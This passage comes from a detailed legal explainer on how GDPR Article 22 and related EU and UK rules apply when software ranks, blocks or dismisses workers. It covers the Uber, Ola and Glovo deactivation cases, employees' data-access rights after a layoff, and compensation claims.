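A shortlist is harder to classify. The software might reduce the 2,000 engineers to 400, from whom managers then choose 200 to dismiss. Half of those shortlisted keep their jobs, which is far from the "almost all cases" in SCHUFA, so a court would probably treat the managers' choice as the decision. But an engineer on the shortlist could fairly object that it raised her risk of dismissal from one in ten to one in two, and that no manager had the chance to compare her with the 1,600 colleagues the software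 had excluded.

### Automatic messages, lockouts and provisional lists

Article 22 applies to how an employer chooses whom to lay off, not to how it tells them. If managers drew up the list, sending the emails by software does not make the decision automated. If Twitter's senior staff named the people on their teams who should go, as Bloomberg reported in 2022, its mass email raised no problem under this rule, however brutal it was to receive. If software chose the people, having a manager phone them with the news does not make the decision a human one.

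Lockouts work in the same way. A script that closes an account when HR marks someone as leaving only carries out HR's decision. Security software that blocked an engineer because it judged her downloads suspicious would be different. CMS discusses a tool of this general kind, Microsoft Purview, which warns employers about possible data leaks. It concludes that Purview falls outside Article 22 because it evaluates actions rather than members of staff, and because a person must investigate before the employer issues a warning or a dismissal. The argument about investigation is convincing if the employer actually investigates. The distinction between an employee and her actions is less convincing, since an alert about her downloads will usually lead straight to her.

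An employer could also argue that the software's list was only provisional and that people reviewed it during consultation. This fits the ICO's advice on timing, because nobody has lost a job at that stage. Individual meetings with managers who can take someone off the list may well count as real human involvement. But if the software listed 200 people and the company dismissed 198 of them, the list was probably already the decision under SCHUFA. Records of which names came off the list, and why, would show both that the consultation was genuine and that people made the decisions.

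### Few rulings on office staff, and uncertain remedies

Most of the decisions described here concern borrowers, students, bank customers and jobseekers, and the main employment cases are about people who work through apps. There is little case law on office staff, so applying Article 22 to a laid-off engineer means arguing by analogy. The analogy is reasonable, because losing a permanent job is at least as serious as being refused a loan. Cases are probably scarce because employees seldom know whether software ranked them, and because claims about notice, consultation or unfair selection are easier to prove.

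It is also unclear how a breach of Article 22 would affect the dismissal. The GDPR does not say that a dismissal decided by software is void. In Germany, section 134 of the Civil Code makes a legal act void if it violates a statutory prohibition, unless the statute implies otherwise. A dismissed engineer could argue that Article 22 is such a prohibition, since the CJEU has described it as one. Her employer would reply that the article restricts how it makes decisions and does not forbid the dismissal itself, which a manager could have ordered on the same facts. Both arguments are reasonable. In countries where a defective dismissal is usually unfair rather than void, she would do better to use the missing human review as evidence that she was selected unfairly.

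### The UK since February 2026

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive, so Article 22's prohibition still applies to a layoff that software decided in January 2026. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the official text of the parallel rules for law enforcement, gives the same date for its own amendments.

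UK law now treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, which is close to how EU regulators read the older wording. The main change is to the rules for such decisions, which the ICO calls "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*. The employer no longer has to fit one of the three exceptions and can rely on its legitimate interests. It must tell the employee about the decision, let her make representations, give her access to human intervention and allow her to contest the outcome.

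Two restrictions remain. An employer cannot rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a new list of purposes that Parliament has approved in advance. And if the decision uses sensitive data even in part, the employer needs explicit consent, or a reason of substantial public interest together with a contractual need or legal authority. This second restriction could apply to many layoff scores. A score that falls with every day of sick leave arguably uses health data, so an employer that left sick days in the score would probably have no lawful way to make the decision by software alone.

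The ICO published this guidance in draft on 31 March 2026. According to *AI and recruitment*, a note by the law firm Edwin Coe, the final version was expected later in the year. A statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions is to follow. Alongside the draft, the ICO published a report on its work with more than 30 employers. Many said their recruitment software only supported human decisions, but in practice there was often no meaningful human involvement. The employers took part voluntarily and the report covers hiring, so it does not measure what happens in layoffs. But a company that misjudges its own hiring software could easily make the same mistake when it cuts jobs.

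If software chooses which London employees to lay off and emails them, the company may comply with data-protection law by offering a proper review afterwards. It would still probably lose unfair dismissal claims for failing to warn or consult anyone. The change in data-protection law matters most to recent hires, because employees generally need two years' service to claim ordinary unfair dismissal. That period falls to six months in January 2027. A company that uses one ranking for London and Dublin must still have a person decide about the Dublin staff before any of them receives the email.

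## Accounts blocked by software: Uber, Ola and Glovo

Most court and regulatory cases about software that ends people's access to work have involved drivers and couriers. Uber won its first contested case over closed accounts in Amsterdam in 2021 but lost most of the appeal in 2023. In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined it almost €825 million for blocking drivers automatically. Italy's regulator fined Glovo's subsidiary Foodinho €5 million in 2024, after Foodinho's system had sent a deactivation message to a courier who had died on the job. Article 22 of the GDPR gives salaried staff the same rights as these drivers and couriers. Most office lockouts would probably not breach it, though, because they carry out a decision that managers have already made.

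### The first Amsterdam rulings, in 2021

Most of the drivers who sued in Amsterdam worked in Britain. They could sue in Amsterdam because Uber's app belongs to a Dutch company, Uber B.V., as the lawyer van Helden explained in *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber* (2021). They had support from the British App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU) and Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps workers obtain their data.

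Uber lost the first case by default on 24 February 2021. The court declared that software alone had decided to close the drivers' accounts and end their contracts, according to a law professor's slides on Zwenneblog (2022). ADCU's *Dutch & UK courts order Uber to reinstate ‘robo-fired’ drivers* reports that the court also ordered Uber to take back six drivers, five of them from the UK, and to compensate them. A London court ordered the city's transport regulator to restore one driver's licence, which the regulator had revoked after Uber reported the dismissal. A driver whose account is closed can therefore lose more than the work from one app. The default judgment is a weak precedent because the court heard only one side.

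In March 2021 the same court decided three cases that Uber and Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, did contest. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021), one concerned four drivers, three from the UK and one from Lisbon. Uber had closed their accounts for alleged fraud, such as collecting cancellation fees by posing as both passenger and driver.

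Uber told the court that its software only flagged accounts. A specialised team then investigated, and two of its members had to agree before Uber closed an account. Dutch civil procedure treats undisputed statements as proven, and the drivers had not disputed this one. The court therefore found that people had made the decisions, and it refused the drivers an explanation of the software. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) calls this part of the litigation clear-cut because a whole team had decided.

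In the other two cases, drivers sought data on how the apps managed them, hoping it would help prove that they were employees. The judges found that Uber's system for matching drivers with passengers did not affect drivers significantly enough to fall under Article 22. They took the same view of several of Ola's systems, but not of its automatic penalties, which deducted money from drivers when the software classified a ride as invalid. Ola had to disclose the main criteria for these penalties and their role in the decision. Gellert and his co-authors believed that no European court had previously ordered a company to explain an automated decision under the GDPR.

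### The 2023 appeal and the "symbolic" review

The drivers appealed, and on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided all three contested cases largely in their favour.

| Question | District Court, March 2021 | Court of Appeal, April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Did software alone close the four Uber accounts? | No; the drivers had not disputed Uber's description of its review | Yes for three drivers; no for the one Uber had interviewed |
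| Did automatic ride allocation fall under Article 22? | No | Yes |
| Did Ola have to explain its earnings profiles of drivers? | No | Yes |

In TaxiPoint, the drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, gave a longer list of processes that the appeal court had placed under Article 22, including setting prices, rating drivers and calculating the probability that a driver was committing fraud.

The ruling on the closed accounts depended on evidence. According to *Uber judgment*, an analysis by the law firm BDK Advokati, software called ERAF was supposed to check for fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of Uber's risk team were then supposed to make the final decision. Internal protocols required them to consider other facts and circumstances besides the software's output.

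On appeal, the drivers argued that the review by Uber's team in Kraków had not been meaningful. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber failed to show that its manual investigations were "much more than a purely symbolic act". The court also had no examples or figures showing that the team spoke to drivers after a first warning and a temporary block, before deciding whether to remove them permanently. Uber had not told three of the four drivers exactly what they had done wrong, and the judges saw no evidence that it had given them a chance to reply. In its privacy notice at the time, Uber also said that it used automated decisions to deactivate users for fraud.

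The fourth driver lost because the court accepted that a person had really been involved. Uber said it had interviewed him before closing his account, and nobody disputed this.

Uber's staff in Kraków may have worked carefully, but the company brought no proof of it. If the team had cleared, for example, 300 of every 1,000 drivers whom the software flagged, that would have been strong evidence that the reviewers could and did change the outcome. The court did not hold that a two-person review is always inadequate.

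The interviewed driver also failed to get an explanation of the software, because the court limited that right to solely automated decisions. It relied partly on the English and French texts of the GDPR. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on the three judgments, argues that both texts also allow a broader reading. He cites a 2020 case in which the Austrian data-protection authority granted an explanation even though the decision was only partly automated. His objection is strong, because a company that adds a genuine human reviewer escapes the duty to explain a score that may still have heavily influenced the result.

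### What Uber and Ola had to disclose

The Court of Appeal required the companies to disclose the factors that their systems considered and how much weight each carried "at an aggregate level", according to a union translation. The disclosure had to be enough for a driver to understand the reasons for a decision or to challenge it. For Ola, this covered the fraud probability score, the earnings profile and the allocation of rides, according to WageIndicator. Ola also had to give drivers the data they had provided in a format that other software can read, and the court held that a PDF does not qualify.

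Uber and Ola argued that fraudsters would use such information to avoid detection, and that their methods were trade secrets. The court held that these concerns did not justify refusing all information, because the companies could disclose part of it and still protect their secrets. Fountain Court Chambers (2023), written by a barrister who had advised the drivers' lawyer, reports that the judges also found the companies' secrecy disproportionate when weighed against the harm of unexplained dismissals.

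The worry about fraudsters is reasonable, because a driver who learns exactly how long a detour triggers an alert can stay just below the limit. The same argument would be much weaker in a layoff, because an engineer who has already lost her job can no longer improve her score. At most, her remaining colleagues could adjust their behaviour before the next round.

Uber did not fully comply. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* reports that it gave two drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal, more detail only about the human review, which the appeal court had already dismissed as symbolic. On 5 October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had explained nothing about the automated part of the decisions. The judge, R.A. Dudok van Heel, wrote that Uber might be "deliberately trying to withhold certain information" to protect its business model.

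Uber owed the drivers €4,000 for each day of non-compliance, with no upper limit, and by then the total had reached €584,000 for 146 days. The judge thought the uncapped penalty could be enough to make Uber comply. At that rate, a full year of non-compliance would cost €1.46 million, which Uber could easily afford if it valued keeping the information secret. Still, €584,000 is a large sum for the two drivers, and probably far more than either would have won in damages for an unexplained dismissal.

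### The Dutch fine of August 2026

The Dutch fine arose from a complaint that the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, made to the French regulator in 2020 on behalf of 171 Uber drivers and extended in 2021. The Dutch authority investigated because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the same complaint had already led to fines of €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly and €290 million in 2024 for sending their data outside the EU.

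The new decision, dated 17 August 2026, covers conduct between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems temporarily blocked drivers they flagged for suspected fraud, such as taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare. They also blocked drivers with low customer ratings, at first temporarily and then, if the ratings stayed low, permanently. CNIL describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. The Dutch authority found that the decisions breached Article 22 and that Uber breached Article 13 by not telling drivers enough about them. It fined Uber €824,990,000. According to the European Data Protection Board's October 2026 summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber has stopped the practice and has appealed. No court has yet ruled on the fine.

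The Amsterdam judges had to decide how much a human review must achieve to count. The Dutch authority did not, because it found that nobody had reviewed these blocks. It addressed that question in draft guidance in March 2025. Under the draft, according to PPC Land (2026), reviewers must have real authority to overrule the software and must use it when a case calls for it.

Uber told the Associated Press that the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago" (ABC News, *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts*, 2026). This may help Uber reduce the fine, but a company can still be liable for a breach it has ended.

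Uber's claim that it never automated permanent removals fits poorly with the 2023 appeal judgment, in which it failed to prove that its team in Kraków had decided to remove three drivers permanently. The two cases differ, however, because those drivers were accused of fraud, while the authority's finding on permanent blocks concerned ratings.

The company bases its argument that few drivers were affected on the 126 people it removed over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one of about five years and leaves out everyone the software temporarily blocked. The authority has not published a total, so outsiders cannot compare the fine with the number of drivers who lost income.

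The authority based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, about €44.5 billion. The law allowed a maximum of 4% of that, or €1.78 billion, so the fine is slightly under half the maximum. Sterling ranks it as the second-largest under the GDPR, behind the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023. Uber is also still contesting its fines from 2023 and 2024. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis, which found that courts had annulled or companies were challenging close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then. The finding that Uber broke the law will probably survive the appeal more easily than the amount of the fine.

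None of the fine goes to the drivers, who have to claim compensation themselves. PersonalData.io, the Swiss group that helped the French drivers, is preparing a class action. WIE International, a foundation linked to Worker Info Exchange, has already begun a broader case in the Netherlands. Its *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from the summons, describes a claim on behalf of everyone who has driven for Uber since December 2020 in the UK and six EU countries. The foundation wants the court to rule that Article 22 also forbids Uber to set drivers' pay and allocate rides by software alone. Consultants working for the foundation made a preliminary estimate that 48% of the Dutch drivers in their data ended up earning less per hour. If the foundation wins, the ruling could affect any employer whose software sets bonuses or distributes work.

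### A message to a courier who had died

In October 2022 a car hit Sebastian Galassi, a 26-year-old student, while he was making a delivery for Glovo in Florence. He died in hospital. About a day later, Glovo sent him an automated message saying it had deactivated his account because he had not complied with its terms and conditions. Glovo apologised to his family.

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, opened an investigation after the press reported his death. In November 2024 it fined Foodinho €5 million for unlawfully using the data of more than 35,000 riders. It found that Foodinho made automated decisions without the safeguards that Article 22 requires, both through its "excellence score", the ranking that also featured in the Palermo reinstatement case, and through its system for assigning orders. Riders had no proper way to reach a person, give their side or contest a result.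 The Garante ordered Foodinho to rewrite the messages that riders receive when it blocks or deactivates their accounts, and banned it from using facial recognition to check riders' identity. It also found that the company had passed riders' locations to other firms without telling them.

The Garante had already fined Foodinho €2.6 million in 2021, partly because riders could not obtain human intervention, and Foodinho contested that fine in court. Three years later the Garante found the same fault again. Its second fine came to roughly €143 per rider.

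A person who knew about the accident would presumably not have sent Galassi the message. The message prompted the investigation, but the fine was based on how Foodinho treated all its riders.

### From blocked drivers to locked-out engineers

The GDPR, including Article 22, applies regardless of employment status. In January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal declined to treat all Uber drivers as employees, according to Eurofound's *Uber ruling Dutch court rejects blanket employee status for drivers* (2026). In 2023 the same court had upheld three drivers' rights under Article 22 without needing to decide whether they were employees.

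| | Platform deactivation | Office lockout in a layoff |
|---|---|---|
| Usual trigger | A fraud alert or a low rating | Managers' decision to cut the job |
| Role of software | Often decides on the block itself | Carries out the block; may have ranked staff beforehand |
| Immediate loss | Income from the app | Access to work and colleagues, while pay normally continues |
| Where Article 22 may apply | To the block | To the choice of who goes |

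The difference in pay also affects how serious a temporary block is. The Dutch authority treated even temporary blocks as significant because drivers could not earn while blocked. An engineer whom security software locks out for two days still receives her salary, so a court might well find that the block did not affect her significantly. Her case would be much stronger if the employer then dismissed her solely because of the software's alert.

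Uber's automatic blocks have more in common with Twitter's ultimatum of November 2022 than with an ordinary layoff. If a script closed the accounts of the roughly 35 people in Dublin who did not click "yes", perhaps nobody considered any of them individually, a point the Irish rulings did not examine. The Dutch authority found that Uber was in breach even though people had presumably chosen the rating below which its software removed drivers. The cases differ because a rating reflects customers' opinions, while a missing click is a simple fact. Even so, the Uber decision makes it risky for an employer in the EU to argue, as Twitter could have, that people set the rule in advance and the software only applied it.

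The interview with the Uber driver who lost his appeal persuaded the court that a person had been involved. Many office employers have to hold such a meeting anyway. An employer that meets each engineer before deciding, and records what the engineer said and whether it changed anything, will have much better evidence than Uber had.

Technology staff could also complain to a regulator together, through a non-profit organisation, as the French drivers did. But the drivers waited six years for a decision, and the deadlines for challenging a dismissal are much shorter. An engineer would have to sue first and try to find out during the case how the employer chose her for dismissal.

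## What dismissed staff can obtain from systems they can no longer open

An employer that has closed a dismissed employee's account must still give her a copy of the personal data it holds about her if she asks. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, it must also tell her why it uses the data, where they came from, who receives them and how long it expects to keep them. UK law has much the same rule. Article 15 does not give her a right to log in again, but much of what would help her in a dispute, such as managers' notes and ranking spreadsheets, was never in her own account.

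A dismissed employee can use an access request to find out how her employer chose whom to dismiss. The first copy is free, and she does not have to give a reason. But the process is slow, and in Germany and Spain her deadline to sue over the dismissal usually falls before the employer's deadline to answer.

### What counts as a copy

The Court of Justice ruled on the meaning of "copy" in 2023, in an Austrian case about CRIF, a credit-reporting company. A man had asked CRIF for the emails and database extracts containing his data, and CRIF sent him a summary list. The CJEU's *GDPR* (2023), a press release on the ruling, says that people must receive a "faithful and intelligible reproduction" of all their data, so a general description is not enough. But the right covers the data rather than the documents containing them, so a company has to supply extracts or whole documents only if the person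 could not otherwise exercise their rights effectively.

The court added that people need context to understand data that a company generates about them from other data, such as a layoff score. Lena, the Munich engineer, would learn little from a score of 48 unless she knew that it covered 12 months, including her six months of parental leave. This argument doesn't depend on Article 22, so the employer can't defeat it by showing that managers reviewed the scores.

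Managers' written opinions are also personal data. In a German case, an employer hired a law firm to investigate an executive after three whistleblowers complained about her management style. The employer then relied on the firm's report when it asked the authorities for permission to dismiss her during parental leave, which they refused. She asked for complete copies of the report. According to Heuking's *No Entitlement to a Copy of a Compliance Report* (2026), the Federal Labour Court held in April 2026 that the assessments of her were personal data but the law firm's legal analysis was not, and that she did not need the whole document to exercise her rights.

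The employee could still read the final report because the Munich Higher Labour Court had treated it as part of her personnel file, which German employees may inspect and, within reason, copy. The law firm Heuking warns employers that a document is more likely to count as part of that file once they have used it for a personnel measure. On that reasoning, a dismissed engineer could ask to see the part of a layoff ranking that concerns her.

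| Material | What she can normally get | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Her ratings and scores | The figures, with enough context to understand them | Trade secrets in the formula |
| Ranking notes | What they say about her | Colleagues' data; legal advice |
| Emails she sent or received | Disputed in France; elsewhere at least the personal data in them | Other people's rights; sheer volume |
| Managers' emails about her | The passages that concern her | Other people's rights; legal advice |
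| Logs of who opened her file | Dates and purposes | Names of the staff who opened it |
| Colleagues' scores | Nothing that identifies them | Their own data-protection rights |

The employer cannot use these limits to refuse everything. The Court of Justice expects a company to look for a way of answering that does not infringe other people's rights, for example by blacking out names. That works in a ranking of 2,000 engineers but not in a team of four, where everyone would know whose score was whose.

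UK law expressly exempts data covered by legal privilege, the confidentiality of legal advice, from access requests. It also exempts data used for management planning if disclosure would harm the business. An employer could use the planning exemption to keep a redundancy plan secret before announcing it, but would find that hard once the dismissal emails had gone out.

### Who opened the file, and how the score works

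*Case C-579/21* concerned an employee of the Finnish bank Pankki S who was also its customer. In 2014 he learned that colleagues had looked up his customer data several times. The bank later dismissed him, and on 29 May 2018 he asked it who had looked, when and why. Three months later it gave him some of the reasons but no names. In June 2023 the CJEU held that he had a right to the dates and purposes of the searches. He could have the names only if he needed them to exercise his rights effectively, and a court would then have to take the employees' interests into account.

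A laid-off engineer could use this ruling to ask when and why anyone opened her performance reviews in the weeks before the layoff. If the software ranked employees on a Monday, the layoff emails went out that Friday, and nobody opened her reviews in between, she has some evidence that no person considered her case. The evidence is not conclusive, because a manager may have worked from an exported spreadsheet or from memory. The Californian employees suing Meta have no comparable way to rebut the company's account.

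Login records are personal data. The Cour de cassation (2025) held that IP addresses in an employer's log files identify people indirectly. An employee who suspects that her employer counted the hours she spent online can therefore ask for the records it used.

If software made the decision, a dismissed employee can also ask how. The Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling of February 2025 concerned a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. The assessor had withheld details as trade secrets. Privacy Laws & Business reports that the Court of Justice required an intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the customer's data, and that a complex formula or a description of every step is not enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it may have to show the information to the regulator or court, which then decides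 how much the customer gets.

The judgment suggests that a company might explain how far different data would have changed the result. Lena's employer could tell her that she completed 48 changes in six months, so at the same rate she would have completed 96 in a year and ranked first instead of last. She could then see what had gone wrong without the formula or anyone else's score.

The right to this explanation is certain only for decisions that fall under Article 22, and employers will often reply that managers made the decision. That reply is still useful, because it commits the employer to a position it may later have to prove. In *Vermutung der Benachteiligung schwerbehinderter Bewerber bei Verstoß gegen Förderpflichten* (ArbG München, 2026), the Munich Labour Court ordered an employer to tell a job applicant whether it had used automated decisions or profiling and, if so, what logic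 they followed.

### Work emails in France

French courts disagree about whether employees can obtain their old work emails. The Cour de cassation considered the question in *Pourvoi n° 23-19.022* (2025). The consultancy Publicis Sapient France had dismissed an associate director in March 2018, and he asked for the emails he had sent and received. The company sent payslips, contract documents and papers about his car and parking space, but withheld the emails without giving a reason. It later argued that work emails are not personal data and that the right of access does not extend to documents. On 18 June 2025 the court rejected both arguments and held that the employer must provide the content of the emails and their metadata, such as times and recipients, unless this would harm other people's rights.

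Six months later, the Cour d'appel de Paris refused a very similar request (*RG n° 25/04270*, 2025). The claimant had inspected accounts for the professional body of notaries in the Paris region, which dismissed him for poor performance. The court reasoned that he already knew his own correspondence and that, unless he proved otherwise, the only personal data in it were his name and email address. In its view, an access request is meant to let people check whether an organisation is handling their data lawfully and accurately, not to get them a copy of their work correspondence.

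BCLP's *Courriels professionnels et demandes d'accès aux données personnelles* (2026), a law firm's note, argues that the Paris court was correcting misleading wording, and notes that both the French regulator and the European Data Protection Board distinguish data from documents. Lawyers are waiting for the Cour de cassation to rule again. Until it does, its June 2025 ruling carries more authority than the Paris court's.

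The Paris court's description of emails is too narrow. A message telling an engineer that her work is late again contains an opinion about her, which is personal data as the German court understood it. But a monthly report on server costs reveals almost nothing about the person who received it. Employers can also fairly object to the volume. Someone who handled 30 emails a day for six years has about 40,000, and checking each for ten seconds would take about 110 hours.

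An employee can avoid most of this dispute by making a narrow request, such as one for all messages about her performance or her selection for dismissal between 1 September and 4 November. That would also cover emails between managers, which she has never seen, so the employer could not reply that she already knew what they said.

### Requests made with a lawsuit in mind

On 19 March 2026, the CJEU gave employers a new argument for refusing access requests. According to the court's *A request for access to one's own personal data may be considered abusive* (2026), a company may refuse even a first request as excessive if it proves that the person made it to artificially create grounds for a compensation claim, and not to check how the company uses the data. The case concerned a man in Austria who subscribed to the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a German optician, and sent an access request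 thirteen days later. When the company refused, he claimed at least €1,000. Brillen Rottler said he did this systematically to many companies.

CMS's *Le droit d'accès aux données à caractère personnel n'est pas un droit* suggests that French employers could extend this to staff who request emails as evidence for a lawsuit. It accepts that the employer would have to prove the abuse and cannot demand reasons. But the extension looks doubtful, because the press release lists the right to sue for damage among the rights that an access request serves. The court also held in 2023 that a patient who suspected a dentist of mistakes was entitled to a free copy of the medical records without giving a reason, even if the aim was a claim against the dentist.

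Unlike the newsletter subscriber, who volunteered his data, an engineer also gives her employer data because the job requires it. Loschelder's *Newsletter Datenschutzrecht* (2026) describes the threshold for refusing a first request as high. The proposed Digital Omnibus would add wording on abusive requests.

### Asking in time

The employer must answer an access request without undue delay and within a month at the latest. It may take two more months if the complexity and number of requests make this necessary, but it must say so within the first month. An employer that has dismissed hundreds of people on one day could argue that it needs the extra time.

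Suppose an engineer in Berlin and another in Madrid each receive a valid dismissal letter on Monday 14 September 2026, and the Madrid letter takes effect that day. Both send their employers an access request the same evening. The Berlin engineer must sue within three weeks, by 5 October. The Madrid engineer has 20 working days to sue, which end on 13 October because the 12th is a public holiday. The employers have until 14 October to answer the access requests, or 14 December if they extend the deadline. Either employer can therefore answer on time but after the engineer's deadline to sue has passed, in Madrid by as little as one day.

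| Country | Time to challenge the dismissal | Clock starts | Answer after one month | Answer after three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 3 weeks | Receipt of written notice | Too late | Too late |
| Spain | 20 working days | Day the dismissal takes effect | Usually too late | Too late |
| Netherlands | 2 months | End of the contract | In time | Too late |
| UK | 3 months less a day; the Employment Rights Act 2025 provides for 6 months | End of the contract | In time | A day late under the shorter limit |
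| Italy | 60 days to object in writing, then 180 to go to court | Receipt of the dismissal | In time | In time for the court claim |
| Ireland | 6 months | End of the contract | In time | In time |
| France | 12 months | Notification of the dismissal | In time | In time |

The last two columns assume that the employee sends the request on the day the time limit for suing starts. She gains time if she asks earlier, while she is still serving notice or as soon as she receives a "potentially impacted" email. A Twitter employee in Dublin who asked on 4 November 2022 should have had an answer in early December, around the earliest date the consultation could end. The UK and Spain also pause the time limit during the conciliation that must normally precede a lawsuit, in Spain for up to 15 working days. That pause could be long enough for the Madrid engineer to see the employer's answer before she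 goes to court.

In Germany, it is sensible to sue first. Labour courts accept a short claim filed without a lawyer, and the employer has to prove the reason for a redundancy. The engineer does not need to know on 5 October how the company ranked her. She can ask for the company's reasons during the case and use the access request to check them.

### What courts can order instead

Dismissed staff can sometimes obtain evidence through a court that they could not get through an access request. British tribunals can order both sides to disclose relevant documents, but they are cautious about colleagues' assessments. In *British Aerospace v Green* (1995), where the company had dismissed about 530 of 7,000 workers, the Court of Appeal refused to order disclosure of the retained workers' scores just so that the claimants could look for errors. Employees who allege discrimination or identify a specific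 scoring mistake have a better chance. Ireland's Workplace Relations Commission has no general disclosure procedure, so access requests matter more there, and the six-month limit for complaints normally leaves time for one.

In France, Article 145 of the Code of Civil Procedure lets a judge order disclosure before a lawsuit if there is a legitimate reason to secure evidence. The judge checks whether the documents are necessary to prove the claim and whether disclosure is proportionate, and can narrow the request. A lawyer's article on consultation.avocat.fr cites an October 2024 ruling in which the Cour de cassation held that the GDPR cannot block disclosure that meets these conditions.

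The notaries' inspector also failed this test. His dismissal letter described each alleged error and identified the files concerned, so the court saw no need to give him his whole mailbox. The judges also noted that he could still use his work tools after learning on 10 January 2025 that he might lose his job. An engineer whose account closed before the layoff email arrived would have had no such access, and a letter that gave only a "global reduction" as the reason would leave her with much more to find out.

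The rules on proof can also make up for missing documents. Employers generally have to show why they dismissed someone, and an employer that has to disprove discrimination would probably need to produce the ranking in its defence.

### The mailbox and private files after departure

An employer may keep a departed employee's mailbox for a while to deal with customers and protect its legal position, but may not browse freely through the emails. In an example from CMS's *Tout ce que vous avez toujours voulu savoir sur la messagerie électronique*, an employer looking for proof of misconduct in 2022 has no reason to open emails from 2021. Under French guidance described in ActuIA's *Salariés : droit d'accès aux données et aux courriels professionnels*, an employer may not read emails that are marked personal or turn out to be private, and must give them to the employee as they are if she asks.

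Regulators have fined companies for keeping former workers' email too long. In 2020 Belgium's data-protection authority fined a company €15,000 for leaving a former managing director's address active long after he had gone. The authority expected employers to block the mailbox by the day the person leaves and to use an automatic reply for about a month, or three months at most. Italy's regulator fined a company €80,000 in 2024 for keeping a backup of a former collaborator's emails and using it in a lawsuit.

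Prompt deletion can also hurt the employee if the mailbox contains evidence she needs. Article 18 of the GDPR lets her ask the employer to keep data that it no longer needs but that she requires for a legal claim. She should make this request in her first letter and mention both the mailbox and the ranking data. In the UK, it is a criminal offence to destroy data to prevent its disclosure after someone has requested it.

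Private files are simpler in principle, since an employer has no good reason to keep someone's tax return or family photographs, but separating them from work files can be difficult. The notaries' inspector had a folder called "private and personal" on his hard drive and a similar one on the remote desktop. His former employer invited him to go through them together on 10 April 2025, with a judicial officer present to record what they found. He asked to postpone until after a court hearing on the 14th, but did not call the number he had been given to reschedule. The officer opened the folders without him and found correspondence and files from his inspections, including a backup of his Outlook data. The court refused to order the employer to hand over any of it.

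The procedure was reasonable, although one day's notice was short. An employee is more likely to get her private files back if she lists the ones she wants and where she saved them. A list won't help if the employer has already wiped the laptop remotely, as Twitter apparently did in the UK. If the employer destroyed the only copies of her private files without warning, she might have a claim for compensation.

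### Compensation under Article 82

Article 82 of the GDPR entitles people to compensation for financial or other harm caused by a breach, but they must prove the harm as well as the breach. Natixis, a French bank, dismissed an analyst of automated trading strategies in 2019. The Paris appeal court found that the bank had used his data unlawfully to identify him, but admitted the evidence as indispensable and proportionate. It awarded him €5,000, reasoning that the breach had "necessarily" harmed him. The Cour de cassation annulled the award on 24 June 2026 (*Pourvoi n° 24-22.792*) and sent the question back. The Publicis director had kept his damages because the judges had found that withholding the emails actually harmed him.

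German awards are small. According to heise online's *Too much data in the cloud*, an employee who sued over his employer's test of the HR system Workday asked for €3,000 and won €200 in May 2025. The lawsuit had lasted about seven years, and the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *8 AZR 209/21* made him pay all the costs of the first instance and 14/15 of the costs of both appeals.

The ruling is still useful to employees because the court accepted a brief loss of control over personal data as harm, without proof of further consequences. Geck and Fiedler, in *Germany*, object that almost any unlawful use of data would then count as harm. In February 2025, the same court had required concrete grounds for fearing misuse in a case where the employer had merely answered an access request late. In June 2025, it suspended two more cases about access requests to wait for the Court of Justice, according to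 the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Mitteilung zu den Verfahren* (2025).

*Brillen Rottler* has since confirmed that breaching the right of access can itself lead to compensation. Uncertainty about whether a company has used someone's data can count as harm, but the person must show that she suffered it. CMS argues that an employee who wanted the documents only as evidence has suffered no such harm. An engineer who spent months not knowing whether software had ranked her would have a good answer to that argument, but would probably receive little compensation.

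Severance agreements can remove the right of access. IHK Saarland reports that on 13 May 2025 a German administrative court ruled that a settlement of "all claims" from the employment, known or unknown, also covered the access request. An engineer who wants to see her ranking is therefore safer requesting it, and if possible receiving the answer, before she signs.

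## Whether the EU's newer rules on workplace algorithms cover technology staff

Since 2024 the EU has adopted two laws that regulate software for managing people, the Platform Work Directive and the AI Act. Neither yet gives much protection to a salaried engineer whose employer uses software to rank staff for a layoff. The directive protects people who work through apps, and the parts of the AI Act that would help her do not apply until 2 December 2027. Until then she relies mainly on the GDPR, which the EU is preparing to amend, possibly to her disadvantage.

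### The Platform Work Directive

Directive (EU) 2024/2831 addresses almost exactly what went wrong in the Uber cases. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or end the account of someone who works through a platform. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the person asks for a review, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed the person's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. People can also demand an explanation of decisions that software supported but did not make. One Uber driver lost his appeal in Amsterdam because a person had interviewed him. Under that rule, he could still have found out how the software had assessed him.

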